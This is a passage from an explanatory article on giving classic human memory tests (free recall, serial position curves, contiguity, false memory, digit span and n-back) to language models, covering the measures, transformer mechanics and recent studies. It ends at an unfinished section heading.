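# Human memory experiments run on language models: what free recall, serial position, contiguity and false-memory tests show

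## The human experiments, their measures, and how a language model holds a list

Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have studied human memory with one basic method, in which a person studies some material, most often a list of words, and then takes a test on it. Howard (2022), in *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations*, dates quantitative work of this sort to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 published tests of his own memory for series of nonsense syllables. Over the following century, psychologists settled on a handful of standard tests and collected many human results from them.

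Researchers now give the same tests to large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The tests suit these models because they need only text as input and output. The results sometimes look strikingly human. A model may do better on the beginning and end of a list than on its middle, or accept as "studied" an unstudied word that fits the theme. This likeness could come from a similar mechanism, but the task or the scoring method alone might also produce it. Judging a particular case takes some knowledge of what people did in the original experiments, how psychologists scored their answers, and what the model has available when it answers.

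### Free recall and the serial position curve

In free recall, participants see or hear a list of words, one at a time, and then say or write as many as they can in any order. In the standard version described in *Specialized recall procedures* (Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana, 2026), participants work through many lists in a session, neighbouring lists normally share no words, and the test comes either immediately or after a delay filled with another task. The experimenter gives no hints, whereas in cued recall a person who has studied the pair PUPIL–RIVER is shown PUPIL and must produce RIVER. Because participants in free recall must retrieve the words without prompts, psychologists study the order in which they recall the words as well as how many they recall.

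The usual baseline is an experiment that Bennet Murdock published in 1962. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* reports 103 participants, all students on an introductory psychology course, in six groups. Three groups heard lists of 10, 15 or 20 words at two seconds a word, and the other three heard lists of 20, 30 or 40 words at one second a word. Psychologists still test theories on these data. The archived copy in Quail's *Analyzing Murdock (1962) Free Recall Data*, a tutorial for a software package that scores recall, has 15 people per group and 80 lists per person, or 7,200 lists in all.

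The serial position curve shows, for each position in the studied list, the proportion of lists on which people recalled the word in that position. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, who apply the human measures to language models, write it as

SPC(i) = (1/N) × Σ R(n,i)

where N is the number of lists and R(n,i) is 1 if the word at position i of list n turned up anywhere in the recall, and 0 if it did not. Output order plays no part. Murdock's data give a lopsided U. Kahana (1996), in *Associative retrieval processes in free recall*, describes a small primacy effect, a large recency effect and a generally flat stretch between them. By Simply Psychology's account the primacy effect covers the first three or four words and the recency effect about the last eight.

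Longer lists lower the curve because people recall few extra words from them. Tarnow, in *The Atkinson-Shiffrin model is ill-defined...*, a critique of a well-known theory of short-term memory, calculates that the students recalled an average of 6.4 words from lists of 10, 8.5 from lists of 30 and 8.1 from lists of 40, so the proportion recalled fell from 64% to about 20%. People also recalled less when the words came faster. From lists of 20, they recalled 8.4 words at the slow rate and 6.8 at the fast one. Tarnow measures the strength of primacy by dividing recall of the first word by recall of the least-recalled word in the middle. This ratio was 1.5 for the slow 10-word lists and 3.5 for the fast 40-word lists. For lists of 20, it rose from 2.4 to 3.3 when the words came twice as fast.

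The human participants failed to recall most of the words on a long list, and the U-shaped serial position curve depends on those failures. A model that recalls all 40 words produces a flat line at 1.0, with no primacy or recency effect to compare with the human results.

A companion measure, the probability of first recall, shows where people begin:

PFR(i) = (1/N) × Σ F(n,i)

with F(n,i) equal to 1 when the first word recalled from list n came from position i. It can reveal a preference that the serial position curve hides, because a participant who recalls everything still has to start somewhere. When the test follows the list at once, people typically start with one of the last words, and after a filled delay with one of the first, as Lohnas and colleagues note. Even the senses make a difference. Kahana reports that people who have heard a list tend to start about three words from its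 end, run forward to the last word and then go back for earlier ones, whereas people who have read it tend to start with the last word and work backwards.

### Serial recall, digit span and the effect of the starting point

Serial recall uses the same kind of list, but the person must recall the words in the order studied, and a word normally counts only in its correct position. Digit span is a version of serial recall in which the examiner reads out digits at about one a second, the person repeats them, and the series gets longer until the person fails. The span is the longest series repeated correctly, about seven digits for a healthy adult. In the backward version, the person repeats the digits from last to first and usually manages somewhat fewer.

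Textbook curves show mostly primacy for serial recall and mostly recency for free recall, and theorists have tended to build separate models for each task. Ward, Tan and Grenfell-Essam (2010), in *Examining the relationship between free recall and immediate serial recall*, suspected that list length accounted for much of the difference, because experimenters typically use five or six words for serial recall and 10 to 40 for free recall. In their first experiment, 55 people did free recall on lists of every length from 1 to 15 words, without knowing the length of each list in advance. Each word appeared on the screen for 0.75 seconds, followed by a 0.25-second blank, and at the end of the list participants wrote down the words they could remember.

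With short lists, people tended to start at the first word without being asked to. As lists grew longer, they more often started with one of the last four words. The change was steepest between four and six words, where each extra word cut the share of trials that began with word 1 by about 17 percentage points. Six-word lists are therefore convenient for comparing the two habits, since many participants showed both. The figures below are proportions of words recalled at each position.

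| Six-word lists | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started with word 1, any order accepted | 1.00 | .67 | .59 | .59 | .46 | .53 |
| Started with word 1, correct position required | 1.00 | .63 | .42 | .33 | .17 | .13 |
| Started with one of the last four, any order accepted | .48 | .32 | .44 | .54 | .79 | .88 |

The top two rows come from the same trials and differ only in scoring, which changes the last word's score from .53 to .13 and turns a nearly level curve into a steep slope. The bottom row comes from the same task and participant pool, but only from trials in which recall began near the end of the list, and it shows strong recency. An average over all trials would mix these patterns in proportion to how often participants started in each place.

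Consistent with the earlier work, *Common Modality Effects in Immediate Free Recall and Immediate Serial Recall* (2017) reports no significant difference in performance between free and serial recall when people began recall with the first word. Reading the words aloud produced extended recency in both tasks, while silent reading produced little or none. Human recall curves therefore vary with the procedure, so a comparison with a model needs the same list length, starting point for recall and scoring rule.

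### The order of recall

For some decades, free-recall researchers focused mostly on meaning. People who study a mixed list tend to recall the animals together and the tools together, and an influential 1962 study by Asch and Ebenholtz found that only 18% of successive recalls followed the order of neighbouring words in the list. Kahana returned to the question of list order in 1996, using data from six large experiments, four of them Murdock's. His finer measure was how far apart two successively recalled words had been in the studied list.

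After recalling a word, people were about three times as likely to move to an adjacent word in the list as to a remote one, and about twice as likely to move one step forward as one step back. They also made the short forward moves fastest. The forward preference was strongest over the first few words recalled and then settled at roughly two to one. This preference has some theoretical interest because in cued recall people are about as good at recalling the first word of a pair from the second as the second from the first.

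The standard measure of contiguity today is the conditional response probability, or CRP. For each lag, it divides the number of transitions a person made by the number they could have made. This corrects for small lags being available more often than large ones. In a five-word list, for example, four pairs of words are neighbours but only one pair is four steps apart.

Suppose someone studies five words, numbered 1 to 5, and recalls 3, 4, 2, 5. At each step, only transitions to words not yet recalled count as possible, since people rarely repeat themselves.

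| Word just recalled | Words still open | Possible lags | Lag made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | −2, −1, +1, +2 | +1 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 5 | −3, −2, +1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1, 5 | −1, +3 | +3 |

A lag of +1 was possible twice, from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5, and the person took it once, so CRP(+1) = 1/2. The step from 2 to 3 does not count as a missed chance, because the person had already recalled 3. Counting the other lags the same way gives CRP(−1) = 0/2, CRP(−2) = 1/2, CRP(−3) = 0/1, CRP(+2) = 0/1 and CRP(+3) = 1/1. Fractions from one list are too coarse to mean much, so researchers pool many lists.

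Opportunities are easy to miscount. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, use the recall sequence 3, 1, 4 from a five-item list as an illustration and count one opportunity for lag +1, from 3 to 4. There are two, because item 2 had not yet been recalled and could have followed item 1. The value is zero either way in that example, but in general leaving out an opportunity makes a CRP too high. Kahana's original calculation differed from later ones because it took recall of the second word of each pair as given and left out the first three words recalled. His curves can therefore be compared with later ones in shape but not in exact height.

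Ward and colleagues used the opportunity count, and their averages are a fair baseline for immediate free recall. The CRP was .50 at lag +1, .19 at −1, .16 at +2 and .13 at −2. It was .09 for longer forward moves and .06 for longer backward moves. On their longest lists, the CRP at +1 was still between .3 and .4, while a random choice among the other 14 words would give about .07.

In their data, the CRP rose again to .21 at the most extreme negative lag, the jump from the last word of the list to the first, which is an exception to the smooth decline. Tarnow (2016), in *Contiguity is limited in free recall*, objects to the whole "law of contiguity" on the basis of such long jumps. He complains that published plots usually stop four or five positions either side of zero and average over the whole list. When Murdock's 40-word lists were plotted at full width, the word most often recalled just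 before the first word was the last one. Words from the middle of the list showed two peaks. People most often recalled them right after the word that preceded them in the list and, somewhat less often, right after the list's final word. Only about 25–30% of the transitions to a middle word belonged to the local peak.

Tarnow's own plots also show the peak at +1, but his evidence counts against the stronger claim that the chance of a transition keeps falling as the distance grows. He attributes the far peaks to the boundaries of the list, which make the first and last words stand out. That seems plausible, since people like to start at one end or the other. Comparisons with models should therefore plot every lag. Lohnas and colleagues note that contiguity also survives when participants do a distracting task between words, a finding that has favoured theories in which each word is tied to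 a slowly changing mental context.

The CRP is hard to interpret when someone recalls a list perfectly in order. Someone who recalls 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a CRP of 1 at lag +1 and 0 at every larger forward lag. The CRP is undefined at negative lags, because the person has already recalled every earlier word by the time a backward step could occur. Mechanically copying the list would produce the same CRP. The recall therefore gives no information about whether backward steps would have been rarer than forward ones, even though its plot can look like an extreme form of human contiguity with an extreme forward bias.

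### Recognition and false memory

A recognition test shows the participant one word at a time, some from the list and some new, and asks for a judgement of "old" or "new". The hit rate is the proportion of studied words that the person calls old. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of unstudied words that the person calls old. Neither means much alone, since somebody who says "old" to everything has a perfect hit rate. Psychologists therefore combine them into d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of how well the person tells the two kinds of word apart:

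d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that .50 becomes 0, .84 becomes about 1 and .16 about −1. A person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. A person who says "old" equally often to both kinds of word has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. The formula doesn't give a finite d′ when either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is infinite at those values. Researchers usually correct for this by adding a small constant to the counts. The correction matters more for language models than for people because models quite often make no errors.

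Human recognition depends less on list position than recall does, so its serial position curve is flatter. In a recognition test, the test word itself provides the cue that a person in free recall has to find. A flat curve from a model on a recognition test is therefore not evidence that the model differs from people, and it should not be compared with the steep curve from human recall.

The best-known experiment on false memory, the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task, uses both kinds of test. James Deese devised the lists in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived them in 1995 in *Creating False Memories*. Each list consists of words associated with one missing word, called the critical lure. For example, a participant hears "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired", "dream" and so on, but never "sleep". The instructions don't hint that the list is designed to mislead.

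In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, which used 12-word lists, people falsely recalled the critical lure in 40% of their recall attempts. In the second, which used a larger set of 15-word lists, they did so in 55%. In each case the participant wrote down the missing word without any prompting. False recognition, in which the participant accepts a lure that the experimenter supplies, was more common. On the recognition test at the end of the second experiment, participants called 81% of the lures and 79% of the studied words old for lists they had earlier tried to recall. For lists followed by arithmetic instead of recall, they called 72% of the lures and 65% of the studied words old.

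The same test included words from lists that the participants had never heard. They called 11% of those words old, and 16% of the lures for those lists. From the group averages, d′ is about 2.0 for studied words against unrelated new words, but slightly below zero for studied words against their own lures. The participants were good at telling studied words from new ones, except when the new word was the theme of a list they had heard. A claim that a model shows the DRM effect needs the same comparison with unrelated words, because a model that accepts the lure 80% of the time may also accept unrelated words 80% of the time.

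### Where the list is when a model takes the test

The experimenter gives a language model a text containing an instruction, the list and a question. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. The model's context is the sequence of tokens it has as input when it answers. What the model learned in training, including the fact that "bed" and "sleep" go together, is stored in the network's numerical weights, which do not change during the test.

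Most current models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates that vector through a stack of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Each head computes three further vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The key works rather like a label on a drawer and the value like the contents, while the query is the description of what to look for. To process the current token, the head compares its query q with the key k of each token up to that point, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

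weight of token j = exp(q·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q·k(m)/√d)

output = Σ weight(j) × v(j)

The dot product q·k(j) is large when query and key match, and d is the number of entries in the key vector. The sum in the first line runs over all the tokens available to the head, and the weights add up to 1. If one key matches far better than the rest, the output is almost equal to that token's value, so the head has in effect looked up an item. The output is a blend of values when several keys match about equally. Through training, different heads come to match on different things, such as the identity of a word or its distance from the current one.

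In models that generate text, causal masking lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. This makes the studied list asymmetric even before the model is tested. The vectors for the first word contain nothing about the words that follow, while those for the last word may contain information about all the others. Every later token in the list can also draw on the first word, but no other word in the list can draw on the last.

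While the model writes its answer, the software normally keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so it doesn't have to recompute them. A studied list of 40 words is then stored as keys and values for each word in every layer. These do not fade, and the fortieth word does not push out the first. The model can normally attend to every word until the test is over, much like a person taking an exam with the list still on the desk. This is the biggest difference between the model's situation and that of Ward's participants, for whom each word vanished within a second.

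When a person cannot recall the twentieth word of a list, the memory trace may have weakened or the person may be unable to retrieve it. When a transformer omits that word, its keys and values are usually still available, but the attention heads have given them too little weight or later layers have used them poorly. Some models limit certain layers to a window of recent tokens, and software may cut or summarise the oldest part of a text that is too long for the model, but neither usually affects a list of a few dozen words.

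Lists are also separated differently for people and models. Human participants carry something over from one list to the next, and Lohnas and colleagues note that recall generally gets worse during a session as earlier lists interfere. An experimenter can give a model each list in a fresh context, so that nothing carries over, or put all the lists in one long context. The long context brings interference back, but it also lets the model read every earlier list in full.

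Other architectures are closer to the human predicament. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a state of fixed size, which it updates by a rule of the form

state after token t = f(state after token t−1, token t)

After 40 words the network has only this one state, with no separate record of any word, and it cannot reread the list to recover what the state has lost. The state is the same size after 10 words as after 10,000, so information about different words has to share it, and new words can overwrite old ones. Older recurrent networks relied entirely on such a state, newer state-space models such as Mamba use a refined form of it, and some recent hybrids combine recurrent layers with attention layers. To recall an early word, a purely recurrent network must have kept information about it in the state, whereas a transformer can attend back to the word's stored representation.

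Given a context, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software produces an answer by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the context and running the model again. The context therefore contains the words the model has already recalled as well as the studied words, much as Ward's participants had their own written answers in front of them. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt in principle gives the same answer each time, so researchers have to change the lists to get the kind of variation that human experiments average over.

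Researchers can also read the model's probabilities directly instead of having it write an answer. For recognition, they can compare the probabilities of "old" and "new" after a test word, which gives a graded score where a person gives a single answer. For the order of recall, they can repeat one studied word after the list and measure the probability that each of the other studied words comes next, arranged by lag. The result resembles a CRP curve but has a different denominator. A CRP divides by the opportunities to reach words not yet recalled, whereas next-token probabilities are shares of the whole vocabulary, most of which was not on the list, and they include words a person would already have recalled. If the tokenizer splits a word, the probability of its first piece also differs from the probability of the whole word.

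## Prompted tests of recall: digit spans, word lists and stories

The most direct way to compare a language model with people is to give it the same instructions as a human participant and score what it writes. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, using ten memory tasks, 50 people and nine models, the newest of which were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They did so partly because developers use models as stand-ins for users, students and patients, and a simulated student who never forgets anything is a poor guide to what a real student will remember from a lesson.

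Several tasks were standard laboratory tests, in which participants repeated digits forwards and backwards, judged whether each word in a long series had appeared before, and retold a short story. In other tasks, they kept track of where several characters lived as the characters moved between cities, or studied a map and then answered questions about routes. Human participants used a website that showed the digits one at a time and removed the texts before the questions began. Each model did each task 50 times.

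The digit-span task gave people and models two sequences at each length and ended after two errors at the same length. The score was the longest length at which they got both sequences right. People averaged 6.88 digits, and every model scored the maximum of 20. In the word task, people gave about 34 correct answers before their third error ended the test, while eight of the nine models reached the maximum of 100.

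Wang and colleagues describe the models' memory as near-perfect on all ten tasks, but their detailed results contain exceptions. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, managed only 9 digits backwards and 42 correct answers in the word task. The strangest scores come from the n-back task, in which participants see a series of letters and decide whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. People were right 87% of the time over the 1-, 2- and 3-back versions, compared with 32% for Llama 3.3 70B and zero for one version of Qwen3-30B. Guessing between "same" and "different" would produce a fair number of correct answers, so a zero suggests that the model misread the instructions or answered in the wrong format. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation because the same Qwen model later scored 85% under a set-up that gave it less information.

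### A score for resemblance to people

To compare models with people on one scale, Wang and colleagues calculate how far the distribution of model scores lies from the distribution of human scores. When there are as many model runs as people, the calculation is simple. Sort both sets of scores, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and average the gaps. Then

human-likeness = 1 − (average gap ÷ range of possible scores)

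Suppose three people have digit spans of 5, 7 and 9, and a model scores 20 on all three of its runs. The gaps between the model and the three people are 15, 13 and 11, which average 13. Dividing by 20, the length of the scale, gives 0.65, so the human-likeness is 1 − 0.65, or 0.35. A second model that scores 7 every time has gaps of 2, 0 and 2, which gives a human-likeness of 0.93 even though its runs show none of the variation between people.

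In the real digit-span data, models with a perfect span of 20 had a human-likeness of 0.324. Llama 3 8B had about twice that, 0.677, in a condition where its span was zero, because 0 is closer to the human span of 6.88 than 20 is. Llama 3 8B also had the highest average human-likeness of the nine models across all ten tasks with plain instructions, at 0.766, compared with 0.626 for GPT-5.4 and 0.603 for Claude Opus 4.6. The score measures whether a model gets about as much right as people do, so a weak model can score well for reasons unrelated to human memory.

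### Asking models to forget

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models behave more like people. In one prompt, they told the model that it was simulating a human participant and described the conditions of the experiment, including that the digits would disappear. In a stronger version, they added that humans have limited memory and sometimes make mistakes.

The plain request to simulate a person changed no model's average human-likeness by more than 0.035. On the task about people moving between cities, it improved the memory of three models. Qwen3-Next-80B went from tracking 6.6 people correctly, close to the human score of 6.8, to tracking all 10. The researchers had also reworded the task description for this prompt, so clearer instructions may account for the improvement.

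The reminder about limited memory had a larger but uneven effect, as the digit spans show. The last column gives the results with a four-entry memory store. The human average was 6.88.

| Model | Plain instructions | Reminder of limited memory | Four-entry store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 20 | 0 |
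| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 20 | 12.6 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 20 | 4.3 | 9 |

Retelling a story was the one task on which these prompts helped most models. The researchers used a program that compares the meaning of texts to score how similar each retelling was to the original. People averaged 0.60. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.94 with plain instructions to 0.78 with the reminder, and Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode fell from 1.00 to the human average. But a model can write a vaguer retelling without having lost any of the story, because the full text is still in its context. The lower score shows that it can produce the sort of answer a forgetful person might give.

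The memory store has four labelled entries, a number taken from the common estimate that people can hold about four chunks of information in mind. While the model reads the material, it can write, overwrite or delete notes in these entries, but it cannot add a fifth entry. The researchers then run the model again with the question and the notes but without the original material, so it loses anything it did not write down.

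Using the store brought scores closer to human scores by an average of 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.12 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. The store also did better than simply having the model write a one-paragraph summary and answer from that, at least in the two models on which the researchers compared them. Most of the models' digit spans dropped to between 7 and 9 digits.

Some of that likeness came from the prompt, which described people as forming chunks of one to three items from the start of a sequence and losing the rest once the slots are full. Four entries of two digits each hold eight digits, a normal human span, so the instructions supplied much of the answer. A model that followed them could keep at most 12 digits, but Claude Opus 4.6 recalled 20 and GPT-5.4 recalled 19, so both must have put more than three digits in some entries. A limit of four entries therefore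 does little to restrict recall unless the length of each entry is also enforced.

The errors differ from human ones too. When people got a digit sequence wrong, their answer had the right length 55% of the time. For models with the reminder of limited memory, the figure was 87%, because they often reproduced the whole sequence with one or two digits changed in the middle. Models with the store often gave the beginning of the sequence and stopped, which was more or less what they had been prompted to do. Wang and colleagues also counted how often a wrong digit came straight after another wrong digit. This was 71% for people, 56% for models with the reminder and 94% for models with the store, which often kept only the first few digits.

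Imperfect simulations may still be useful. In another experiment, 100 people each read one version of a fictional biography and answered questions from memory. With the store, Llama 3 8B identified the better-remembered of two documents in about 65% of pairs (chance is 50%). With plain instructions, it did slightly worse than chance. The other models did not improve consistently.

### Learning human errors from data

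A model imitates human forgetting better when it is shown people's actual errors than when it is only told that people make them. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the full responses of five human participants on the digit-span task, its digit spans became more human-like. Responses from the word-recognition task barely helped with digit spans, and digit-span responses barely helped with word recognition. The model seems to have learned what human results on a particular test look like, without any general idea of human forgetting that it could apply to another test.

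Centaur does the same on a much larger scale. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Centaur* as a foundation model of human cognition. According to Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B trained further on 10.7 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including memory experiments. Each training text describes one person's whole session, trial by trial, and the model learns to predict only the person's responses. Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than specialised psychological models did.

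A model trained this way will produce human-like memory scores because human scores were its training target. If people in the data usually fail at nine digits, the model learns to predict failure at that length. It can do this without forgetting any digits, because all nine are still in its context.

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data to find out what such training provides. On new participants in experiments from the training data, models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On 18 experiments outside the training data, size mattered much more, and only three of the fourteen did better than a Qwen3-14B model not trained on human behaviour. The training seems to have taught the models about particular experiments more than about how people think in general.

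Oh and Gobet tested whether these models simply continue patterns in a person's earlier choices, as critics had suspected. They replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders and left the choices in place. The models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training, so they do use the material that participants saw, though the result is little evidence of the mechanism. Oh and Gobet deny that the models are theories of cognition and recommend them for estimating how much of human behaviour in an experiment is predictable. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues (2025) criticise Centaur more harshly, calling its direction a path towards a model of "behavior sans cognition".

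### When a low score comes from misreading the task

Before models reached perfect scores on these tests, some of their failures resembled people's without any prompting to do so. The best-known case is the n-back task, which psychologists use to measure working memory, the ability to hold information briefly and work with it. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 50 sequences of 24 letters for each of the 1-, 2- and 3-back versions. The model's d′, which measures how well it told matches from non-matches, fell steeply as n increased, to about 1 at 3-back. The researchers had set 1 as the threshold, so they put the model's capacity at about three. People's performance also drops markedly at 3-back, and the researchers suggest that the mechanisms might be alike in some respects.

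That is a surprising limit for a transformer, which can attend to all 24 letters throughout. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) used the same letter sequences but made the models name the earlier letter before answering whether it matched the current one. A wrong letter can then show which task the model was doing. Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter every time in the 1-back task but only 9% of the time in the 2-back task, where it almost always named the letter one place back, as if it were still doing the 1-back task. Given four-letter practice examples with immediate feedback, it failed to get two in a row right in ten attempts, even though four letters are too few to exceed anybody's working memory.

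Mid-range models such as GPT-3.5 tended to start with the right task and then switch to a different one. Gemma 2 27B began the 2-back task correctly, but about halfway through the sequence it was more often naming the letter one place back. Hu and Lewis suspected that its earlier mistakes were causing later ones, since a model's earlier answers are part of its context. They replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers, and the more of these the context contained, the more the model continued to give 1-back answers.

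Llama 3.1 70B interpreted the instructions correctly. It named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back, 93% at 3-back and 57% at 10-back. Working through examples of the easier versions first raised the 10-back score to 72%. So performance does decline with n even when a model interprets the task correctly, but the decline is slow, and the model can still often answer correctly far beyond the supposed capacity of three. The human-like drop in GPT-3.5 was probably due in large part to misinterpreting the instructions.

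The answer format may matter almost as much as the model. Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the model that did so well here, scored 32% in the 2026 benchmark, where it had to answer "same" or "different" without first writing out the earlier letter. Newer models mostly do much better, with GPT-5.4 scoring 93% and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 98%.

Gong and colleagues also proposed n-back scores as an indicator of a model's general ability. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*. They found that models with a larger working memory capacity did not do better on problem-solving benchmarks or on other tests of executive function, such as tests of suppressing an automatic response.

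### Judging the order of passages in a book

A more natural test asks people and models to remember the order of passages in a novel. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Sequence Order Recall Task. The participant sees two 50-word passages from a text and says which came first, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The researchers recruited 97 members of the reading site Goodreads who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past 30 days, and collected 990 judgements on 296 pairs of passages. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B received the entire novel in their context, followed by the same pairs.

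People did little better than chance on passages from the same part of the book and improved when the passages were further apart. Both models also improved with distance, reaching at least 70% accuracy on the most distant pairs. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from the human readers' at any distance, and the larger model beat them only on pairs 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. These results are averages for each distance, and Pink and colleagues leave open how well models and people agree on individual pairs.

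The readers had finished the book up to a month earlier and had to rely on memory, while the models had every word available. Readers could have worked out the order of passages from the plot, since the murder must come before its solution, or from a sense of how long ago they had read each one. To test whether the models depended on the plot, the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroys most of the story but leaves the individual sentences readable. Accuracy hardly changed, and the distance effect remained. This result also makes it unlikely that the models relied on the novel having been in their training data. Asking volunteers to read a whole shuffled novel was impractical, so the human strategy remains unknown.

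The researchers found one attention head in each model that seems to supply the information about order. As the model reads, the head's stored values shift along a particular direction with position in the text. When a passage turns up again in the question, the head attends back to the original and retrieves its position. The researchers identified this direction from a long list of random nouns, so it doesn't depend on any book's plot. Removing it from the head's output lowered accuracy by 10–15% in both models. In the smaller model, strengthening it by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%. These results are good causal evidence for how the models do the task. They also make a similar process in people a reasonable hypothesis, and some theories of human memory had already proposed one, but the distance effect that people and models share doesn't confirm it.

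An earlier experiment on the same human data shows that a design inspired by human memory does not guarantee human-like results. Pink, Saxena and Toneva (2025), in *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory*, tested the 8B model with EM-LLM, a modification that cuts the text into episodes wherever the next word is surprising and then retrieves a few episodes at a time instead of attending to everything. Over the full book, the modified model performed at chance, even when it had retrieved the right episodes. Ordinary attention matched the human results much better. The researchers think the retrieved episodes probably lack information about when they occurred.

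### The ceiling, and ways around it

Perfect scores flatten the serial position curve in recognition tests, just as they do in recall tests. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tested recognition after lists of 12 words. The model identified every studied word as old, whether the test came immediately or after some arithmetic, so the curve was flat at 1. This doesn't show that the model retrieves middle words as easily as the first and last ones, because the test was too easy to reveal any difference.

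When a model scores perfectly, testing it on more lists of the same kind is an inefficient way to find errors. A model that misses a middle word once in 100 lists has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 lists without missing it. Using a more capable model wouldn't help either, because it would make even fewer of the errors researchers need to draw a serial position curve.

Harder tests can lower accuracy, as 10-back did for Llama 3.1 70B, and long texts often lower it more at some positions than at others. Accuracy on the book-order task stays below ceiling because judging which of two nearby passages came first is difficult even with the text at hand. But a model may fail a harder test for a reason other than memory, as the n-back results show, so researchers need to examine the wrong answers as well as count them.

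Next-token probabilities avoid the problem in another way. Researchers repeat one studied word and measure the probability that each of the others comes next, as in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026). These probabilities can add up to no more than 1, so the words cannot all score at the maximum, and differences between positions remain visible.

Researchers can also ask a model for only some of the words on a list. Psychologists have done this with people, asking them to recall just one, two or three words from a short list in any order. Even a model with perfect access to the list would have to leave words out, and over many lists the words it gives could come more often from the beginning or the end.

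The order in which a model recalls a complete list could be informative for the same reason. Salvatore and colleagues measure the probability of first recall and the CRP in networks they trained on recall tasks, but there seems to be no comparable analysis of the order in which finished models freely recall a list when prompted. The story-retelling task in the 2026 benchmark doesn't provide one, because its score reflects only the overall similarity between the story and the retelling. A study of recall order would also have to stop the model from copying the list from top to bottom, perhaps by giving it a starting word from the middle and letting it recall the rest in any order.

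## Accuracy by position in lists and long texts

Since 2023, researchers have reported U-shaped curves in many tests of language models, with better performance at the beginning and end than in the middle. They often call these curves serial position effects, after the effect in human memory, but the tests measure three different things. In some, the model must report an item from a list in its context, which is fairly close to what Murdock's students did. In others, it chooses among options, and the curve shows how often it picks each position. In the largest group, it answers a question from a passage somewhere in a long text, and the curve shows its accuracy for each position of the passage. A model can show one of these biases without the others.

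### Lists of facts in early models

Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, stayed closest to the human experiment. He mostly used GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters that had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. He gave it up to 20 sentences like "Paul has a guitar", without asking it to memorise them, then some filler about drinking coffee and going for a walk, and finally the unfinished sentence "Paul has a". He counted the answer as correct if the right object was the most probable next noun. Janik shuffled the names and objects and ran 150 trials for each position, so that a few memorable words could not produce the curve of accuracy by position.

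GPT-J did best on facts near the beginning and end of the list. Its accuracy on the first two or three facts hardly changed as the list got longer, and its accuracy on the last one or two was also fairly stable. The same U-shape appeared when the facts were about people's jobs or the cities they lived in.

Janik repeated the 20-fact test on Pythia, a family of models of widely varying size. All of them showed primacy, but only some showed recency, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no recency at all. Recency was much more consistent in an earlier release of the same models, trained slightly differently. Recency was therefore less reliable than primacy in these models, although it is usually the larger effect in human free recall.

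The test is also a form of cued recall, because the name in the unfinished sentence indicates which fact to find. The model gives only one answer per trial, so its recency cannot come from starting recall near the end of the list, as part of people's recency did in the experiment by Ward and colleagues.

Some of Janik's other results resemble human memory. When he added details to three of the facts, such as that Paul's guitar was electric and he played it in a garage band, accuracy on those facts rose, even though the question didn't involve the details. Long stretches of meaningless filler ("Humpty Dumpty" repeated) lowered accuracy slowly, while ten new facts lowered it much more. The new facts lowered accuracy most when they were about the same people, and the recency effect then disappeared.

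A short delay affected GPT-J very differently from the way it affects people. The model's accuracy was very low when the question came almost immediately after the list, and peaked when about ten repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" separated the two. Janik took this as evidence that recency is not built into the architecture, and suggested that models learn the U-shape from the way people organise their writing. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), however, derives a U-shape from the transformer architecture before any training.

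### Questions about a stack of documents

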